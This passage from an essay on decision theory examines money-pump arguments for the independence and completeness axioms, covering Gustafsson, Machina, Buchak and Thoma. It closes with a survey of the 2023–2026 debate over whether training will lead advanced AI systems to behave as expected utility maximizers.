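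The philosopher David Gauthier offered a reason for sticking to the plan. Had she never adopted it, she would have paid $100 for a one-in-three chance of $3 million. By keeping B, she has a one-in-two chance and has paid nothing, so following the plan still leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Gustafsson, following Michael Bratman, replies that this comparison is no longer relevant, because her alternative to B is now A, which she prefers.

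Here Gustafsson comes closest to begging the question. McClennen wanted to judge a way of choosing by how well it serves the agent over the whole tree, so saying that only her current alternatives matter asserts separability again. Intuition favors Gustafsson, since the resolute agent knowingly takes what she likes less at a time when nothing she wants depends on it. But McClennen can point to the sophisticated agent's $100, and it is hard to find an independent reason to prefer one complaint to the other.

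Alternatively, her preferences might change when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer wants to swap B for A. Gustafsson answers that an agent who must give up her preferences to escape exploitation has not defended them. He adds that if she can change her preferences by adopting a plan, the decision tree should include that as a further option, which can have a cost. If the change costs her $200, for example, she will pay the exploiter $100 instead.

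This reply does not assume separability, and it works well against anyone who defends her original preferences. It works less well against Rabinowicz's wise agent, who might say that her outlook included a readiness to adapt to her plans from the beginning, so she has not retreated from it.

A plan might also remove the agent's ability to depart from it. Gustafsson objects that people can normally still break their plans. An agent who can bind herself to a plan, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast, has an option that the original tree does not contain. This reply does not beg the question, since the tree includes a real chance to swap.

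Finally, she might keep her preference for A over B but act on a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that the axioms apply to her overall preferences. If steadfastness matters enough to determine her choice, it belongs in those preferences and in the description of the outcomes. That seems right, but it does not refute her position and only means that she should state it in terms of more detailed outcomes.

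### What counts as a different outcome

On this last version of resoluteness, she chooses between "A, after abandoning my plan" and "B, as I planned". She can prefer the second, and then choosing it doesn't go against any of her preferences. Hammond had already recognised this loophole in his own argument.

Gustafsson tries to close it by restricting how finely an agent may distinguish outcomes. Under his Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, two final outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

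Gustafsson thinks it is not rational for an agent to care about having stuck to a plan. Her reasons for adopting it no longer apply, and having adopted it is not in itself a reason to carry it out. Nor should she care about avoiding exploitation for its own sake. Once she can no longer keep something for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. He made the same point in a later exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he wrote that an option you could have chosen earlier "should not concern you" now.

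The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, on another forum, objects that Gustafsson seems to assume agents who forget how they reached a node. But separability allows an agent to remember everything. It requires only that what she remembers give her no reason to choose differently among the options she still has.

Part of Gustafsson's case does not apply well to Independence. His main example is an agent with cyclic preferences, who prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. She plans to keep X and turn down a final offer of Z. Gustafsson points out that even when she made the plan, she preferred that she would choose Z over X at the end, so only an attachment to the plan itself could make her follow it. The agent with the million-dollar preferences has a better defense. At the start she preferred that she would keep B, because she prefers BpC to ApC, so her plan reflects a preference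 about that very choice. To dismiss that preference, Gustafsson has to say that it no longer counts once the risk of C has passed, which Machina denied.

Machina's best example of how the past can matter to a choice involves a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either of them outright. After Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although she was indifferent between the children before. This preference seems perfectly rational, and it seems to depend on Benjamin having had a chance.

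Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so for her, Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. Her preference then concerns outcomes and is compatible with separability. But Machina's gambler can likewise say that B after a risk of getting nothing is a different outcome from B without that risk. Gustafsson's reply therefore works only if fairness is worth caring about and a risk that has safely passed is not.

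Many people would agree with him about both, but this is a judgement about what is worth caring about. He acknowledges that it takes him beyond purely formal decision theory, and cites John Broome's view that requirements of rationality would have no force without such judgements. Broome may be right, but someone who thinks a past risk matters has not contradicted herself, and the money pump gives her no new reason to change her mind.

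If Machina's way of judging choices is acceptable, violating independence need not lead to worse plans. *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’* considers an agent who judges each later choice together with what she would have got had chance gone the other way, and who predicts those choices when she plans. Her behaviour is guaranteed to be optimal by her initial preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy weak decomposability. The corresponding independence condition in Leonard Savage's theory is strictly stronger, so some agents can violate it, look ahead, and still do as well as they could by their initial preferences.

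### What resoluteness costs Buchak's theory

Sophisticated agents can suffer sure losses under Buchak's theory, so resolute choice may seem the better option for her. Thoma argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that resolute choice would deprive the theory of much of its point.

Her example comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. He offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets, which have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5 percent chance of an overall loss. Expected utility theory has difficulty with this pattern if he would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the series. Buchak's theory handles it easily. With r(p) = p² and a utility of 1 for each dollar, one bet is worth

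−100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25,

so he refuses it. Two bets together are worth −12.50, three are worth about $9.38, and a hundred are worth $4,004.56.

Suppose that he faces the bets one day at a time. If he is sophisticated and knows which bet is the last, he reasons backward from it and refuses every bet, though he would pay up to $4,004.56 to bind himself to accept them all. If he is resolute, he plans to accept all hundred and does so, but then he no longer shows the caution about single bets that the theory was meant to explain.

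Thoma thinks this generalizes. Most people take small risks throughout their lives, for example when they choose investments, restaurants or ways of getting to work. A resolute agent who plans for her whole life should consider these risks together. As a gamble is repeated, its average value under Buchak's theory approaches its expected utility. So the agent will treat small gambles much as an expected utility maximizer would.

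A defender of Buchak could let the agent consider fewer choices at a time, or be resolute only sometimes. Thoma replies that the theory would then permit almost any pattern of choices about small gambles, depending on how the agent happened to group them. The risk function would no longer describe a stable attitude to risk, and it would give the agent little guidance.

Thoma's argument does not show that turning down a single small bet is always irrational. Stefánsson examines an argument for that conclusion in *Is risk aversion irrational?* and finds that it depends on an assumption that people who accept moderate risk aversion should doubt. Thoma's argument also has less force against the million-dollar preferences, since few people face such choices often enough for the risks to average out. A resolute agent could keep those preferences and still treat everyday gambles much as expected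 utility theory recommends.

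## 2023 to 2026: will advanced AI maximize expected utility?

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI have used money pumps to predict how it will behave. They argue that a capable AI will not keep preferences that lead it to pay for what it could have had for free. If every violation of the axioms can lead to such payments, a capable AI will satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximized expected utility. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to this view, starts by asking why an AI would care that a formalism is popular with academics. The answer, as the title indicates, is that an agent that makes coherent decisions will fit the formalism whether it cares or not.

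The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to this argument in a 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*. He notes that people outside AI safety use money pumps to conclude that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, while people in AI safety use them to conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Neither conclusion is a theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented by expected utility, but not that anyone must or will have such preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that too, but they rely on further assumptions, and Thornley thinks that one assumption in the argument for Completeness is probably false.

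Gustafsson's argument concerns what rationality requires. A prediction about AI also needs a premise about training, because a system could be highly capable and still be irrational in some respects.

### Whether training would remove exploitable preferences

Bales examines that premise in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He accepts that there are exploitation arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and cites Gustafsson for them. He finds only a weaker argument for Continuity, in which an agent pays a penny to avoid a risk no matter how small the risk becomes. That agent gets something for her penny, so she does not suffer a sure loss.

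The case for the premise is that developers, and eventually AI systems themselves, will work hard to make AI competent, and that market competition will add to the pressure to do so. Since exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this work should tend to remove them. Bales thinks it will remove some, but that the drawbacks of removing all of them probably outweigh the benefits.

He gives two reasons to expect a small benefit. First, an exploitable preference does harm only if someone exploits it, and that person would have to know the preference and control something the AI wants. Second, such a person could also use fraud, threats or better information, which work just as well against an agent that maximizes expected utility.

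Repairing an AI's preferences takes work that could go into something more useful, such as reasoning about financial markets. Maximizing expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. And an AI that designs its own successor may not want to repair its preferences. If it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, a successor without the cycle might pay to swap Z for X, which the original AI would regard as paying to be worse off. Bales adds that company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce such cycles.

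The first of these points is weaker for Independence than for cyclic preferences, because an agent who violates Independence can lose out without meeting an exploiter. In the case Briggs used against Buchak's theory, Rhoda turns down free information that comes with a bonus. An AI that decides whether to run a test before it acts faces similar choices all the time. If it looked ahead as Rhoda does, it would sometimes refuse free evidence, and its developers would have a reason to correct this even if nobody tried to exploit it. They could do so by making it satisfy Independence, but also by making it stick to its plans.

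Bales also doubts that the conclusion would be informative. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences look cyclic, but perhaps it values a banana most at the first moment, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, in which case it is maximizing utility. So we can't predict what a system will do from the fact that it maximizes utility unless we also know what kinds of things it cares about. Gustafsson's limit on how finely an agent may distinguish outcomes does not help, because it restricts what an agent may rationally care about, and a trained system may care about something else.

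Bales thinks one can defend the claim that training will push AI towards behaving like an expected utility maximizer, mostly in situations that arise often or where exploitation is a real danger. This seems right, though it leaves open how far training will push it.

### Why Completeness matters

The first step of the argument also has a gap, because expected utility theory requires strong Independence, and Gustafsson's argument for strong Independence assumes Completeness.

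Consider an agent who prefers one prospect to another only if expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both rank it higher. If the two theories disagree, she has a preferential gap. Take the numbers from Buchak's illustration, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and r(p) = p²:

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10/11 chance of $5M | 1.82 | 1.65 |
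| $1M for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |

She prefers the 10/11 chance of $5 million to the certain $1 million, since both theories favor it. Mixing each of these options, at 11 percent, with an 89 percent chance of $1 million gives Allais Gambles 2 and 1, respectively. The theories disagree about which gamble is better, so she has no preference between them, which violates strong Independence.

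She satisfies weak Independence, because she never prefers a prospect with a lower expected utility and mixing never reverses the order of expected utilities. She also satisfies Transitivity, Continuity and the dominance principles, because both theories satisfy them. Completeness is the only axiom behind Gustafsson's argument for strong Independence that she violates.

Souring does not help against her as it did against the indifferent agent. Even with every prize $1,000 lower, Gamble 2 still has the higher expected utility and the lower risk-weighted value, so the gap remains.

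### The Precaution Money Pump

Despite his doubts in 2021, Gustafsson offers a money pump for Completeness in the 2022 book. Suppose that an agent has a preferential gap between a job in Oslo and a job in Lisbon, and that a few hundred dollars either way would not settle the matter. She already has the Oslo job. An exploiter will make her up to four offers, each only if she declines the one before, and she knows this from the start:

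| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| First | Oslo, less $100 | Second offer |
| Second | Oslo, less $200 | Third offer |
| Third | Lisbon | Fourth offer |
| Fourth | Lisbon, less $100 | Keeps Oslo |

She could keep the Oslo job for free by declining every offer. Instead she reasons backward:

1. At the fourth offer, she prefers neither option, so she might choose either.
2. At the third, declining might leave her with Lisbon less $100, which is worse than Lisbon, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to Lisbon. So she accepts.
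3. At the second, she is therefore choosing between Oslo less $200 and Lisbon. She might choose either.
4. At the first, declining might leave her with Oslo less $200, which is worse than Oslo less $100, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to that. So she accepts, and pays $100 for the job she already had.

Simpler trees show only that an agent with a gap might lose money, since she might equally well trade one job for the other without losing any. In this tree she has to pay, provided she is cautious at the first and third offers.

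Gustafsson defends this caution with a smaller decision tree. Suppose that she can keep the Oslo job or give it up for a choice between Lisbon and Oslo less $100. If she gives it up and then takes Oslo less $100, she has paid for a job she could have kept for free, so one of her choices was irrational. It must have been the first, because by the second she could no longer keep Oslo for free and she did not prefer Lisbon to Oslo less $100. Gustafsson adds that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent does later, so giving up Oslo is irrational even if she then takes Lisbon.

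If she is certain that she will take Lisbon, she has nothing to guard against, so the last step is hard to accept. Gustafsson replies that the argument assumes nothing about her beliefs, and that the objection is tempting only if one thinks it would be irrational for her to depart from her way of breaking ties. Requiring her to keep to it would violate Decision-Tree Separability.

### Keeping to a plan unless one prefers to leave it

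Thornley rejects the assumption that advanced agents will not follow policies such as refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down. An AI with this policy that gave up Oslo for the later choice would not then take Oslo less $100. It never has to act against a preference, because it has no preference between Oslo less $100 and Lisbon.

Gustafsson calls this the conservative approach, on which an agent keeps to her plan unless she prefers to leave it. He responded to a proposal of this kind in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that when the agent chooses between Oslo less $100 and Lisbon, she has no reason to rule out Oslo less $100, because no option still available dominates it. He also argued that she cannot justify the policy by saying that it protects her against money pumps, since satisfying Completeness would protect her too. And he saw no reason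 why separability should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

This reply has some force as an argument about rationality. Gustafsson needs to claim only that breaking the policy would not be irrational, not that following it would be. It is hard to see what would be irrational about taking either of two options when the agent prefers neither.

The argument is much weaker as a prediction about AI. A trained system does not need a reason to follow the policy. It loses nothing as long as it follows the policy, which only requires it to remember what it turned down. Both the policy and Completeness protect against this kind of exploitation, so we cannot infer from the pressure to avoid exploitation which one training will produce.

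The same policy protects the agent who waits for the two theories to agree. Suppose she plans to walk away from an exploiter's offers and departs from that plan only for something she prefers. Every departure raises her expected utility, so she cannot end up with a soured version of what she would have had by walking away. She therefore violates strong Independence without being exploited or acting against her preferences. This undercuts the coherence argument even if Gustafsson is entirely right about weak Independence.

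### Agents that do not update

The conservative approach does not help the agent with the million-dollar preferences, because she comes to prefer abandoning her plan. To avoid exploitation, she has to be resolute in a stronger sense. AI researchers have their own version of this idea.

An updateless agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do after every possible observation, and judges it from the standpoint she had before observing anything. She then follows the policy whatever she observes. If the agent with the million-dollar preferences were updateless, she would keep the coin flip for $3 million, because the policy of keeping it looked better at the outset.

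In a December 2022 comment, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, concluded from this possibility that the concept of expected utility maximization is "a mistake". As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes that when you make an observation, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his comment at length.

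This fits the arguments of Hammond and Gustafsson, since both rely on separability. It also fits a 2012 argument by Benja Fallenstein, even though that argument concerns an ideal reasoner who chooses once, among complete plans. Fallenstein held that if one result of an experiment would make an action more attractive to you, and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. This requires judging the action separately under each result, which is the step that Machina rejected.

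Still, an agent can give up an argument for Independence without violating the axiom. One commenter on the post pointed out that an updateless agent can satisfy it when choosing among policies. The originator of updateless decision theory commented that his first write-up still used expected utility to deal with uncertainty about mathematics, as a placeholder until someone found the right method. So updateless AI systems would not necessarily violate Independence, but money pumps would give them no reason to satisfy it.

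There is some reason to expect agents of this kind. Another commenter used a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds an agent stranded in a desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him on arrival. Once in town, she would gain nothing by paying, so if she considers only what is still possible, she would not pay, and the driver leaves her behind. If she could change beforehand how she makes decisions, she would. Gustafsson treats such a change as another option in the decision tree. For an AI that can modify itself or design its successor, that option may often be available.

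### The 2026 exchange about resoluteness

*On The Independence Axiom* argues that AI researchers should abandon expected utility theory. It accepts Hammond's derivation of Independence but argues that an agent can violate the axiom and still avoid money pumps if she carries out her plans and does not judge each node only by what is still possible. The original version said that sophisticated agents avoid money pumps too.

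Thornley replied in the comments that a sophisticated agent who violates Independence can be money-pumped. The author accepted this and added a note that sophisticated choice "is really exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not". The post's argument therefore depends entirely on resolute choice.

Thornley also objected that the post did not address Gustafsson's case against resoluteness. In his summary, a resolute agent must either act against her preferences or change them. The author answered that his agent does neither, because at every node she prefers whatever is best for the whole trajectory, and this preference never changes.

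This answer is consistent, but it repeats Machina's position, so it does not settle the dispute over separability. It is also in tension with the author's reply to another objection. Thornley had suggested that people with Allais preferences may want to avoid the extra disappointment of missing a near-certain million, in which case they are choosing between different outcomes and do not violate Independence. The author replied that if outcomes may include such details, no behavior could count against the axiom. But a preference about whole trajectories also depends on more than the money the agent ends up with.

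The post's main example of a resolute agent comes from ergodicity economics, a program associated with the physicist Ole Peters, which evaluates gambles by how fast wealth grows over time. Suppose a fair coin flip adds 50 percent to your stake or takes away 40 percent. If you stake everything, your expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a win and a loss multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many rounds you will almost certainly lose nearly all of it. If you stake a quarter of your wealth each time, which gives the fastest long-run growth, a win and a loss multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so it will almost certainly grow over many rounds.

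The author claims that an agent who bets in this way violates Independence. Several commenters disagreed. One noted that an agent who maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth would stake exactly the same amount, and she satisfies Independence. The author replied that the two agents differ when gains and losses are fixed sums instead of shares of wealth, because an agent who follows ergodicity economics then ignores risk, while one with logarithmic utility remains cautious. The commenter answered that the agent with logarithmic utility is barely cautious about bets that are small compared with her wealth, and that ignoring risk in large bets could ruin an agent.

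The author then gave an example of a violation. An agent might prefer A to B when each is mixed with a process in which wealth multiplies, but B to A when each is mixed with one in which wealth grows by fixed sums. These preferences would violate Independence, but the example assumes that ergodicity economics provides a way to evaluate such mixtures. One commenter asked what an agent should do if she does not yet know which kind of bet she will face. Another argued that the theory cannot compare some gambles, so it violates Completeness instead. The critics seem to have the better case, because using different utility functions in different situations violates Independence only if the agent also ranks mixtures of those situations in a way that conflicts with the axiom.

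The betting example bears on which AI systems would prosper. A commenter asked whether AI agents that satisfy Independence would come to control more resources in a market with many kinds of agent. Another replied that the answer depends on how one measures control, since agents who maximize expected resources will do well if the measure is expected resources. In repeated bets, an agent who always stakes everything has the highest expected wealth but is almost certain to end up with very little. Over a long series, the agent who always stakes a quarter of her wealth will almost certainly have more than one who always stakes any other fixed share. Such competition would favor her, and she behaves like an expected utility maximizer with logarithmic utility.
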